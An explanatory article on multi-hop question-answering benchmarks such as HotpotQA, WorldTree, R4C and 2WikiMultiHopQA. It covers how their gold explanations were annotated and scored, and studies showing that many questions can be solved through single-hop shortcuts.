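# Multi-hop explanation benchmarks: HotpotQA, WorldTree and whether their explanations explain

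## Benchmarks that ask for an answer and an explanation

Multi-hop explanation benchmarks are collections of questions that each take several facts to answer, together with the facts that human annotators judged to support or explain each answer. Researchers in natural language processing use them to test question-answering systems. A system returns an answer and the facts behind it, and a program compares both with what the annotators recorded. The two main examples are HotpotQA, with about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, and WorldTree, with about 5,000 questions from American school science exams. Both teams speak of explanations, but they asked their annotators for rather different things.

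### Benchmark, gold annotation and hop

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues describe a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. The metric summarizes a system's successes and failures as a single score. Raji and colleagues also discuss construct validity, which is how well the dataset and metric represent the ability researchers want to measure. A good score for "explaining" is evidence of that ability only to the extent that the dataset and metric represent it.

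Each item in a test dataset pairs an input with a desired output, which researchers call the reference, the ground truth or the gold (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). A gold annotation is a desired output that a person has recorded. Most question-answering benchmarks need only a gold answer. HotpotQA and WorldTree add a gold explanation, the set of facts that annotators recorded for a question. The set is called gold because models are scored against it, and other sets of facts might also explain the answer.

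A hop is one step of reasoning that takes a fact from one source and uses it to reach or interpret the next. The invented question "In which country was the designer of the Larkmoor Bridge born?" takes two hops, from bridge to designer and from designer to birthplace. An article about the bridge contains the sentence "Teresa Carvalho designed the Larkmoor Bridge," and an article about Carvalho contains the sentence "Carvalho was born in Porto." The reader needs both sentences, using the name in the first to find the second, and then answers "Portugal". A third article, about the ferry that used to cross the river, doesn't help. Researchers call such a paragraph a distractor.

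Perhaps the Larkmoor question has three hops, since the reader also has to know that Porto is in Portugal. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the definition of a hop ambiguous. In some datasets a hop is a move between documents, and in others it is a move between sections of one long document. They accept that a step of common-sense knowledge can count as a hop, but leave such steps out of their formal definition for simplicity. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts one hop for each separate document used, however much the reader takes from it. By that definition, the Larkmoor question would go from two hops to one if an editor merged the two articles, although the reasoning would stay the same.

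*XHotpotQA* (2026), a cross-lingual benchmark that builds on HotpotQA's format, uses a stricter definition. It counts a question as strictly multi-hop only if the question needs at least two steps of inference and no smaller part of the evidence, taken with everything that part depends on, entails the answer. Evidence entails an answer if the answer must be true whenever the evidence is true. Attaching several facts to a question therefore does not prove that several are needed to answer it.

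### What is explained and what explains it

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, divide an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained, and the explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops for a moment before rising quickly. The sentence reporting this is the explanandum. The explanans includes particular conditions, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and widens, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than the glass does. Philosophers have disputed Hempel and Oppenheim's account of what makes an explanans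 adequate, but the two terms are still used.

In a benchmark, it is easy to lose sight of what is being explained (the explanandum). In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets with human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) observe that these explanations address, explicitly or implicitly, why an input has its label. For the Larkmoor question, the explanandum is then that "Portugal" is the correct answer, and the sentences about Carvalho are the explanans. Someone who wanted to know why Carvalho was born in Portugal would need information about her parents instead.

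In other questions, the two things to be explained are more closely related. One WorldTree question is about what water molecules do as water starts to freeze, and the correct answer is that they decrease in speed. The fact that molecules move more slowly as a substance cools is relevant both to why that answer is correct and to why the molecules slow down.

### Precision, recall and F1

To score an explanation, a program usually treats it as a set of facts and measures how far it overlaps with the gold set. Suppose the gold explanation has four facts and a model returns five, of which three are in the gold set. Precision is the share of the returned facts that are gold, here 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of the gold facts that the model returned, here 3/4 or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

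$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model could get perfect recall by returning every sentence it was given. If four of 50 sentences were gold facts, its precision would be 4/50, or 0.08. The ordinary average of 0.08 and 1 is 0.54, but F1 is about 0.15. A model that returned only one gold fact would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40.

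### Why researchers began to collect explanations

Between 2016 and 2018, several groups concluded that correct answers alone were not enough to evaluate question-answering systems. School science exams had become a popular test for these systems, and most of the questions were multiple choice. In *What's in an Explanation?*, Jansen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a system can pick the right option by guessing or after faulty retrieval or inference, and that the exams offered no direct way to measure how well a system explained its choice. They wrote gold explanations for 363 questions. They also cited an error analysis in which a system that retrieved passages gave complete explanations for 45% of questions and a system that combined sentences did so for 60%. Both gave completely incorrect explanations about 20% of the time.

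The same worry arose outside science exams. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, cite an earlier program that sorted texts on Christianity from texts on atheism with 94% accuracy by relying on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Their own dataset contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote an explanation for each pair. Camburu and colleagues then trained networks that saw only the second sentence, which should make the task impossible. On the first 100 test items, such a network still got 66 labels right, but one trained to write the explanations got only about 7 right. The sample was small and graded by hand, and the network was of modest size, but the result shows why explanations looked harder to get right by accident.

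Researchers also hoped explanations would improve training. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, objected that earlier datasets taught systems the answer but not which facts led to it. When they trained their own model to pick out the supporting sentences as well as the answer, its answer F1 rose from 56.19 to 58.28. When they gave the model only the supporting sentences to read, its F1 was 66.98. They took the gap as a sign that there were probably better ways to use the sentences in training. Camburu and colleagues saw no gain in accuracy from training one model to explain as well as to label. It scored 83.96%, against 84.01% without the explanations.

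Another reason to ask for explanations was to help people who rely on the answers. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) points to science and medicine, where a lack of trust and the difficulty of catching serious errors held back adoption. A readable justification might help with both if it was correct, but in Camburu and colleagues' experiment it often was not. Among the first 100 test items, only about 35% of those the model labelled correctly also had a correct explanation. A version that wrote the explanation first and derived the label from it reached 64%, but its label accuracy was about two points lower.

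In 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović listed 65 datasets with human explanations. Researchers used these explanations as extra training data, as examples for training models to explain their own predictions, and as a standard for judging models' explanations.

### HotpotQA and WorldTree

HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of paragraphs from the English Wikipedia, chosen so that a question could link the two, and the workers wrote the questions. Yang and colleagues give "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" as an example of the kind of question they wanted. The reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. The answer is a stretch of text from the paragraphs, or yes or no. Each worker also marked the sentences used to reach the answer, which are called supporting facts.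 The explanation in HotpotQA is therefore a selection of existing sentences, none of which were written to explain the answer.

WorldTree began in 2018 with 1,680 questions, and *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) has 5,114. The questions come from standardized exams in 12 US states, for students aged roughly 8 to 14. Trained annotators wrote the explanations, not crowd workers. Each annotator on the 2018 project needed about 60 hours of training, and Xie and colleagues estimate that writing one explanation and having a second annotator review it took about 15 minutes. This largely explains why WorldTree has less than a twentieth as many questions as HotpotQA. The annotators built each explanation from a shared store of 9,216 short facts, adding new ones when a fact they needed was missing, and linked the facts by the words they share. An explanation has about six facts on average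 and can have as many as 16. The explanation for the question about freezing water includes a definition of freezing, the fact that water is a kind of substance, and even the fact that to slow down means to decrease speed.

Xie and colleagues distinguish between marking the facts relevant to an answer and supplying a complete set that explains it in detail. WorldTree's annotators aimed for a complete set. Wiegreffe and Marasović also classify the two benchmarks separately, with HotpotQA under "highlights", which are parts of the input that someone has picked out, and WorldTree under "structured" explanations, which people write within set constraints.

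### Four questions in one word

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that "explanation" is an overloaded term in this research. Some datasets record evidence, some record part of the mechanism that leads from the evidence to the label, and some record a procedure to follow. Highlighted sentences count as evidence, and Tan concludes that "evidence alone does not *explain*" because it doesn't show how the label follows. A benchmark that scores explanations raises at least four questions, which call for different kinds of evidence and are best considered separately.

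The sentences about Carvalho support the answer because they are relevant to where the designer was born, but the article on the ferry does not support it.

The two Larkmoor sentences do not quite entail the answer. They place the birth in Porto, but the reader must already know that Porto is in Portugal. Adding a sentence that states this would complete the entailment.

On most philosophical theories of explanation, a set of claims can be true and well supported without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species accurately without explaining how the bird came to look or behave as it does. Similarly, with the geography added, the Larkmoor sentences prove that Carvalho was born in Portugal, but they don't explain why she was born there.

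A model can cite the right sentences without having used them to reach its answer. It might guess "Portugal" because Carvalho is a common Portuguese surname, then list the two sentences because they mention the bridge and its designer. Its explanation would match the gold one exactly, for an F1 of 1. Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish plausibility, which is how well people think an explanation supports the answer, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the way the model reached its decision. Researchers use overlap with human annotations to measure plausibility. To measure faithfulness, they have to test the model itself, for example by removing the cited sentences to see whether the answer changes.

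## What HotpotQA's supporting facts record

For each HotpotQA question, a program picked two paragraphs, and one crowd worker both wrote the question from them and marked its supporting facts. The contents of a gold explanation depend on how the program picked the paragraphs and on what the worker had to mark.

### How workers wrote the questions

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs and found that most sets were unsuited to meaningful multi-hop questions. They therefore looked for pairs of related paragraphs. They took the first paragraph of every article in the October 2017 English Wikipedia and built a graph from the hyperlinks, with an edge from article *a* to article *b* if the first paragraph of *a* links to *b*. The subject of *b* can then usually serve as a bridge entity that connects the two paragraphs. In the question about when Radiohead's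 singer and songwriter was born, the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

Some linked articles make poor bridges. Many articles link to countries but have little else in common with them, and few workers could write a good question about the IPv4 internet protocol. Yang and colleagues checked sample pairs by hand from each of 591 categories of popular pages and kept the categories that usually allowed a multi-hop question. The program then picked a bridge entity at random from the pages in those categories, picked an article that linked to it, and showed a worker the first paragraph of each.

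This procedure produced about three quarters of the questions. The rest are comparison questions, for which the program drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth. Some of these had to be yes/no questions, because other comparisons can be answered from a single article. Anyone who has read the article on Iron Maiden can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" without opening the one on AC/DC. The question of whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles.

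HotpotQA does not record how a worker got from the paragraphs to the question. In *Reasoning Circuits*, Kulshreshtha and Rumshisky (2022) reconstructed the steps to train a model to write multi-hop questions. For a bridge question, the worker takes one statement about the bridge entity from each paragraph and joins them. In one example, the joined statement is that Romy Ruyssen headlined an Invicta Fighting Championships event against Marloes Coenen, who is a Dutch mixed martial artist. The worker then replaces Coenen's name with "a Dutch mixed martial artist" and asks for the name of the event. They had to annotate these steps themselves, and did so for 204 questions.

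After writing a question, the worker marked its supporting facts. Yang and colleagues describe these variously as the sentences the worker used, the sentences that determine the answer and the sentences necessary to reach it. These descriptions can refer to different sentences, since people often use sentences they don't need. Workers also had little reason to deliberate over borderline cases, because they earned bonuses for writing more questions than other workers or for writing more per hour.

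### Splits and settings

Yang and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty. They first read three to ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who together had written over 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sample needed only one of the two paragraphs, they put all of that worker's questions into a set called train-easy. They then split the remaining questions into parts and tested a baseline model on each part after training it on the others. The model answered 60% of these questions correctly with high confidence, and those became train-medium. They divided the rest at random into four sets.

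| Split | Contents | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| train-easy | Mostly single-hop | 18,089 |
| train-medium | Multi-hop, baseline right and confident | 56,814 |
| train-hard | Multi-hop, baseline wrong or unsure | 15,661 |
| Development | As train-hard | 7,405 |
| Test, distractor setting | As train-hard | 7,405 |
| Test, full-wiki setting | As train-hard | 7,405 |

HotpotQA's development and test questions are the ones a 2018 model could not reliably answer, and they aren't typical of what the crowd workers wrote. Questions that require finding the one entity with several given properties made up 32% of a sample from train-medium but only 15% of a sample from the harder sets.

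In the distractor setting, a model receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the gold paragraphs that the worker saw, and the other eight are distractors that a search program retrieved from Wikipedia because their wording resembled the question's. In the full-wiki setting, the model has to find the evidence among the first paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles. The baseline model's answer F1, out of 100, was 58.99 in the distractor setting and 34.40 in the full-wiki setting. Its F1 for supporting facts fell from 66.62 to 40.69.

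### Reasoning and answer types

To see what kinds of reasoning the questions called for, Yang and colleagues classified 100 development and test questions by hand.

| What the reader has to do | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a bridge entity, then find a fact about it | 42% | Which team does the most valuable player of a 2015 basketball tournament play for? |
| Compare two entities | 27% | Did the bands LostAlone and Guster have equally many members? |
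| Find the entity with several properties | 15% | Which former Pittsburgh Pirate had the nickname "The Cobra"? |
| Infer a property of one entity through another | 6% | Which city is Marine Air Control Group 28 in? |
| Combine more than two supporting facts in some other way | 2% | Which other towns merged into the ward that gave Yodobashi Camera its name? |
| Read only one paragraph | 6% | |
| (Unanswerable) | 2% | |

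The HotpotQA paper also classifies a sample of 100 answers. People were the largest group at 30%, followed by groups and organizations (13%), locations (10%), dates (9%), numbers (8%) and artworks (8%). Yes or no answers made up 6%, and the rest were adjectives, an event and assorted nouns. The classification has no category for reasons or causes. The typical HotpotQA question is about who, what, where or when, though a sample of 100 could miss a rare "why" question.

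### The Mother Love Bone question

Yang and colleagues illustrate the dataset with a question about Mother Love Bone, a Seattle rock band. One of its members died just before the release of the album *Apple*, and the task is to name that member's former band. The answer is Malfunkshun. The two paragraphs contain eight sentences, and the worker marked five of them:

- Sentence 1: *Return to Olympus* is the only album by the alternative rock band Malfunkshun.
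- Sentence 2: It came out after the band had broken up and its lead singer, Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone", had died in 1990.
- Sentence 4: Mother Love Bone was an American rock band that formed in Seattle in 1987.
- Sentence 6: The personality and compositions of the frontman, Andrew Wood, helped the group to rise in the Seattle music scene.
- Sentence 7: Wood died days before the planned release of the band's debut album, *Apple*.

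Sentence 7 identifies the member as Wood. Sentence 2 describes him as the lead singer of an earlier band, which sentence 1 names. Sentence 4 gives where and when Mother Love Bone formed, which the question doesn't require. Sentence 6 confirms that this Wood is Andrew Wood of Mother Love Bone, but sentence 2 already connects him to the group. Sentences 1, 2 and 7 are therefore enough, provided that the reader can see the paragraphs' titles. Even a reader who saw only sentences 1 and 2 could make a good guess at the answer.

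The worker had reason to include sentence 6, because someone checking the answer would probably read it on the way to sentence 7 and find the full name helpful. The five sentences are a reasonable record of what a person used, but they are not the smallest set that supports the answer.

### Joint F1

HotpotQA scores the answer and the supporting facts separately, each by exact match and by F1. For the answer, precision and recall count the words that overlap with the gold answer. For the supporting facts, they count sentences. A joint score combines the two by multiplying the precisions and the recalls:

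$$P_{\text{joint}} = P_{\text{ans}} \times P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{ans}} \times R_{\text{sup}}$$

$$\text{Joint } F_1 = \frac{2 \times P_{\text{joint}} \times R_{\text{joint}}}{P_{\text{joint}} + R_{\text{joint}}}$$

Suppose a model answers "Malfunkshun" and returns sentences 1, 2 and 3. Sentence 3, about the guitarist who compiled the album, is not in the gold set. The answer's precision and recall are both 1, so the joint precision is 2/3 and the joint recall is 2/5:

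$$\text{Joint } F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{5}}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{5}} = 0.5$$

Joint exact match is 0 because it requires both the answer and the set of sentences to be exactly right. If the answer shared no words with the gold answer, joint F1 would also be 0, whatever sentences the model returned.

A model that returned only sentences 1, 2 and 7, which are enough to answer the question, would have perfect precision, a recall of 3/5 and a joint F1 of 0.75. If it returned all eight sentences in both paragraphs, its precision would be 5/8 and its recall 1, for a slightly higher joint F1 of 0.77. The distractors make returning everything score much lower, but only if the model can't tell which two paragraphs matter. When Yang and colleagues gave their baseline just the gold paragraphs for 1,000 questions, its supporting-fact F1 was 90.41, compared with 74.67 when the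 distractors were included.

Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer the same 1,000 questions and mark supporting sentences. They compared the original worker with whichever new worker matched best. The answers matched exactly for 83.6% of the questions, but the sets of supporting facts matched exactly for only 61.5%. For more than a third of the questions, none of the new workers marked the same sentences as the original one. The differences were mostly small, with an F1 of 91.40 for answers and 90.04 for supporting facts. A set of sentences also has more ways to differ than a short answer does. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing supporting facts may be inherently more subjective.

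Models have since caught up with the workers on this measure. The top entry on the HotpotQA website's leaderboard for the distractor setting, Beam Retrieval from August 2023, reached an F1 of 85.04 for answers and 90.09 for supporting facts, and matched the gold set exactly for 66.25% of the questions. The comparison with workers is loose, since the model was scored against a single gold set on a different sample. A model trained on some 90,000 examples could also have learned which sentences workers tend to mark. Another entry, a two-step model from 2021, had an answer F1 of 80.36 but matched the gold sentences exactly for only 1.10% of the questions.

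### Order, links and inference steps

*Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) distinguishes datasets that annotate a reasoning path from those that annotate a set of supporting evidence. HotpotQA's supporting facts are a set. The data format on the *hotpot qa* page of TensorFlow's dataset catalogue gives each fact as a paragraph title and a sentence number. It has no field for which sentence comes first, how two sentences connect or what follows from them together.

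Answering the question about Marine Air Control Group 28 takes two marked sentences and an assumption that the gold explanation leaves out. One marked sentence places Marine Tactical Air Command Squadron 28 at the Cherry Point air station, and the other places Cherry Point in Havelock, North Carolina. Neither mentions the group, so the reader has to assume that it shares a base with the squadron. In *Locate Then Ask*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) split the question into two steps, asking first for the group's base and then for the city where that base is. An earlier system had started with the useless sub-question "Which Marine Air Control Group 28?" and gave a wrong answer.

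Wang and colleagues built a system that picks sentences and writes a sub-question for each hop. Its joint F1 on HotpotQA was 74.27, compared with 74.21 for the best earlier system in their comparison. HotpotQA has no gold sub-questions, so better sub-questions can raise this score only by improving the final answer or the final set of sentences.

### R4C: derivations written as triples

In *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) objected that whole sentences are too coarse. Sentence 1 of the Mother Love Bone example contains two facts, that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Inoue et al. consider only the second relevant to the reasoning. That is debatable, since the first helps the reader see which band sentence 2 is about, but marking whole sentences can't record either view.

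They asked workers to write derivations instead. A derivation is a set of short steps, each a triple of two noun phrases and the relation between them. In the instructions' example, a question about the birthday of Barack Obama's wife, workers had to write that Michelle Obama is his wife as well as give her date of birth. The derivation for the Mother Love Bone question appears on the team's Japanese-language poster, 井之上, Stenetorp and 乾 (2020), *機械読解システムの推論過程のベンチマークの構築*. Four of its five triples record that Malfunkshun was an alternative rock band, that Andrew Wood was its lead singer, that he was a member of Mother Love Bone, and that he died shortly before *Apple* came out. The last is "Malfunkshun | is former of | Mother Love Bone".

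The repeated names supply the links that the marked sentences lack. The last triple is clumsy English, but it records an inference, since neither paragraph calls Malfunkshun anyone's former band and the reader has to work that out from the order of events. Other derivations leave out the final inference. For the question of whether the directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the two triples record that each was American, and the reader makes the comparison. R4C also does not score the order of the steps.

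Inoue and colleagues started from 6,000 HotpotQA questions. Of 256 workers who took a qualification test, 45 passed, and three of them annotated each question. After filtering, the dataset had 13,764 derivations, three for each of 4,588 questions. About two thirds of the derivations have only two steps. Judges checked derivations from the development data. For 95.2% of these, a majority considered the derivation sufficient to answer the question without the articles, although agreement between individual judges was fairly low. Two experts found that 48 of 50 sampled steps followed from their source sentences.

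To score a derivation, a program pairs its steps with the gold steps to maximize their total similarity, measured by how many characters would have to change to turn one step into the other. In one example, a model returns three steps, the gold derivation has five, and the best pairing gives similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, for a total of 1.9. Precision is 1.9/3, or 0.63, and recall is 1.9/5, or 0.38. The program repeats this for all three gold derivations and keeps the best match.

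Scores depend a good deal on which gold derivation is used. When qualified workers wrote new derivations for 100 questions, their F1 was 69.0 against one gold derivation and 75.6 against the best of three. Inoue and colleagues also tried a program that extracted every relation from the correct supporting sentences. It recovered about half of the gold content, but its precision was only 11.4, so most of what it extracted was not in the gold derivation. A simpler program that took only the main verb of each sentence and the phrase after it did much better, with an F1 of 55.4. These are still the only two systems on the leaderboard of the project's website, R4C.

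### 2WikiMultiHopQA: evidence from a database

R4C is too small to train a large model from scratch. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated from templates. The facts came from Wikidata, which stores statements as triples of a subject, a property and an object, and the text came from Wikipedia. Each question has an answer, supporting sentences and a set of evidence triples.

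One question is about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The first evidence triple gives the 6th Earl as his father, and the second gives the 5th Earl as the father of the 6th. To generate such questions, Ho and colleagues used 28 logical rules, in this case:

$$\text{father}(a,b) \land \text{father}(b,c) \Rightarrow \text{grandfather}(a,c)$$

The rule justifies the step from the two triples to the answer, but it is not part of the evidence, so a model can reproduce the gold triples without outputting the rule.

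Questions of this kind, which Ho and colleagues call inference questions, number only 7,478. The largest group, with 86,979 questions, links two facts through a relation that has no single word for it, such as who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*. There are also 57,989 comparisons and 40,160 questions that combine a comparison with a bridge, such as which of two films has the older director. One question begins with "why" ("Why did the founder of Versus die?"), but the reader only has to find that Gianni Versace founded Versus and then look up how he died.

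For questions with a bridge, the program checked that the first paragraph mentioned the bridge entity and did not contain the answer. A model designed for single-hop questions still solved about 80% of the full dataset. Ho and colleagues put the questions it solved in the training data and, like Yang and colleagues, kept harder ones for development and testing.

Joint F1 is calculated from the product of the precisions for the answer, supporting sentences and evidence triples, and the product of their recalls. An extended version of the HotpotQA baseline had a test F1 of 43.93 for answers, 65.26 for supporting sentences and 14.94 for evidence triples, with a joint F1 of 5.41. On inference questions, its answer F1 was 62.60 but its evidence F1 was 2.85. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible for the low evidence score, since the model predicted relations from the question,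 and a question about a grandfather does not mention the relation "father".

Ho and colleagues take the low evidence scores as a sign that triples test reasoning in a way that marking sentences can't. But some of the difficulty is in matching names. Graduate students who tried 100 of the questions averaged an F1 of 92.63 for sentences but only 75.63 for triples. Ho and colleagues suspect this was mainly because Wikidata lists several names for the same person and the gold triples accept just one.

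Generating the annotations by program also introduced errors that a human annotator would be less likely to make. For each triple, the program chose the first sentence that contained the triple's object. For (Rakel Dink, spouse, Hrant Dink), it chose a sentence describing her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation, which does not establish that they were married. Ho and colleagues checked 100 training questions by hand and found eight in which the sentence did not match the triple.

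## Whether HotpotQA questions need more than one hop

Yang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 questions and judged that a reader could answer only six of them from one of the two gold paragraphs alone. In 2019, three other groups found that one paragraph, or even one sentence, was often enough. The groups were partly counting different things, because whether a question needs more than one hop depends on the text that comes with it.

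### The bonobo question

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The question is meant to take two hops. One gold paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the other gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) prints all ten paragraphs that come with this question. The eight distractors are about places, including a nature reserve in northern France, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana and several Caribbean islands. The French name in the question seems to have brought in paragraphs with other French names. One distractor mentions goats on an island, but only the bonobo paragraph describes an animal. A reader can therefore find the former name there without knowing what the reserve protects.

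If the distractors included paragraphs on a gorilla and an okapi, each with a former name, the same question would need both hops. Whether a question requires a hop therefore depends on the text that comes with it. The hop is required if a reader can't single out the correct answer from that text without it.

Proving the answer, however, requires the paragraph on the reserve, because nothing else in the text shows that the reserve protects bonobos. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *REALHOP*. They call a hop conceptually necessary if removing its evidence leaves no sufficient path to the answer in the text, and behaviorally necessary for a model if the model answers correctly with the evidence but not without it. The first hop in the bonobo question is arguably necessary only in the conceptual sense.

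### Reading one paragraph at a time

To find out how common such questions were, Min and colleagues built a model based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their model read the question with one paragraph at a time, so it could not combine paragraphs. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score.

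This model had an answer F1 of 67.08 in the distractor setting, compared with 58.28 for the HotpotQA baseline and 69.76 for the best system on the leaderboard in March 2019. Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words, starting at the question word, so the bonobo question became "What is the former name". The model's F1 on these shortened questions was still 52.13.

People did well with one gold paragraph too. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in natural language processing. Those who had all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.37. A different group, who had the eight distractors and only the gold paragraph containing the answer, scored 82.06.

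Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both hops | 27 | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? |
| Weak distractors | 35 | What government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? |
| Redundant evidence | 26 | Which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
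| Plain single-hop | 8 | When did Poison's album *Shut Up, Make Love* come out? |
| Wrong or ambiguous gold answer | 4 | |

The paragraphs for the Hefferline question describe several universities, so the reader has to find out which one employed him. In the ten paragraphs for the Corliss Archer question, only one actress held a government position, so the reader can identify her without using the film. Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, so the question's description of him is redundant whatever the distractors are.

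Min and colleagues used rules to sort comparison questions by their wording. They classed 45% as needing both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. For another 36%, whether one paragraph is enough depends on the facts. If Hot Rod is not a magazine, the reader can answer "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" without looking up the second title. The single-paragraph model's F1 was about 55 on both groups, close to chance for questions that mostly have two possible answers. It scored 70.54 on the 17% that one paragraph can settle, such as which of two writers was from England. These single-paragraph questions have the same flaw as the Iron Maiden question that Yang and colleagues had warned against.

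Comparison questions make up about 21% of the development set. If Min and colleagues' sample of bridge questions is representative, roughly 31% to 38% of all development questions need both paragraphs in the distractor setting.

Yang and colleagues' 6% is much lower than the single-hop share this implies because they used the two gold paragraphs to classify the reasoning each question called for. The search program supplied the distractors separately, and the crowd workers never saw them. A question with weak distractors would therefore have counted as multi-hop. The 6% is close to Min and colleagues' 8% for plain single-hop questions, so the two groups probably agreed about those. They seem to have differed over questions with redundant evidence, which mention facts from both paragraphs but let the reader ignore some of them.

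### Matching words in a single sentence

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their model even further. It scored each sentence separately against the question and only had to pick one containing the answer. It did so for 57.2% of HotpotQA's development questions, compared with 5.4% for random picks. On SQuAD, a dataset of mostly single-hop questions, the same model reached 88.0%.

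One of their examples is about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader should first learn that the company is the Oberoi Group. But the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" shares so many words with the question that a model can find it directly. Chen and Durrett point out that finding the sentence is easier than extracting the answer, especially when the sentence contains several plausible answers, so 57.2% may be an overestimate.

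They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random entities from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A model that saw only the question and the ten options chose correctly 68.01% of the time. A model that also read the paragraphs did only slightly better, at 70.01%. Many of the random options must have been the wrong type of answer, so they were probably easier to rule out than carefully chosen ones.

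In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" for a way to reach the correct answer that skips one or more of the intended hops. Their example is the question of what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics organization, in 1992. A reader can search for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" and find "World's Best Goalkeeper" without learning that the father is Peter Schmeichel. They found such shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

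One suggestion for making questions require more than one hop is to keep the last part vague. "What government position" gives a model much less text to match than "voted by the IFFHS in 1992", and another paragraph is more likely to mention a second government position than a second IFFHS vote from 1992.

### Adversarial distractors

Better distractors would fix the problem if weak distractors were its only cause. Jiang and Bansal made new ones by altering the paragraph that contained the answer. One question is about the location of the headquarters of singer Sachin Warrier's former employer. The original paragraph places Tata Consultancy Services in Mumbai, and the altered one places "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" in Delhi. The altered paragraph matches the question's wording equally well, but Warrier never worked for that company, so Mumbai remains the only correct answer. Jiang and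 Bansal checked 50 of these items and found none in which the new paragraph contradicted the original answer.

Adding altered paragraphs lowered a standard model's exact-match score from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3% of the cases where the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its new answer overlapped with an altered paragraph. Training on similar paragraphs raised the score to 37.65. A version that also learned to pick out the supporting facts fell only to 34.00, and reached 44.65 after the extra training. Learning from the gold explanations therefore seems to have made the model less dependent on shortcuts.

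Some questions need only one hop, whatever distractor paragraphs are added. For example, one asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* identifies it as her directorial debut and names the producers.

For each question, Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs closest to it in wording, then kept as distractors the eight that their single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 after retraining on distractors chosen the same way. When they also limited the distractors to paragraphs about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as people, F1 fell to 40.73 and recovered to 58.42 after retraining.

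The recovery after retraining is more informative than the earlier drop in scores. Jiang and Bansal's retrained model may have learned to combine paragraphs, but Min and colleagues' model could not do so, and its F1 of 60.10 must have come from single paragraphs and guessing. The new distractors had lowered that model's score without making the second paragraph necessary.

### Testing the sub-questions

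A model that could combine paragraphs might still rely on shortcuts. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested this in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...* by splitting each of 1,000 bridge questions into two sub-questions. A program wrote the sub-questions, and people checked and corrected them.

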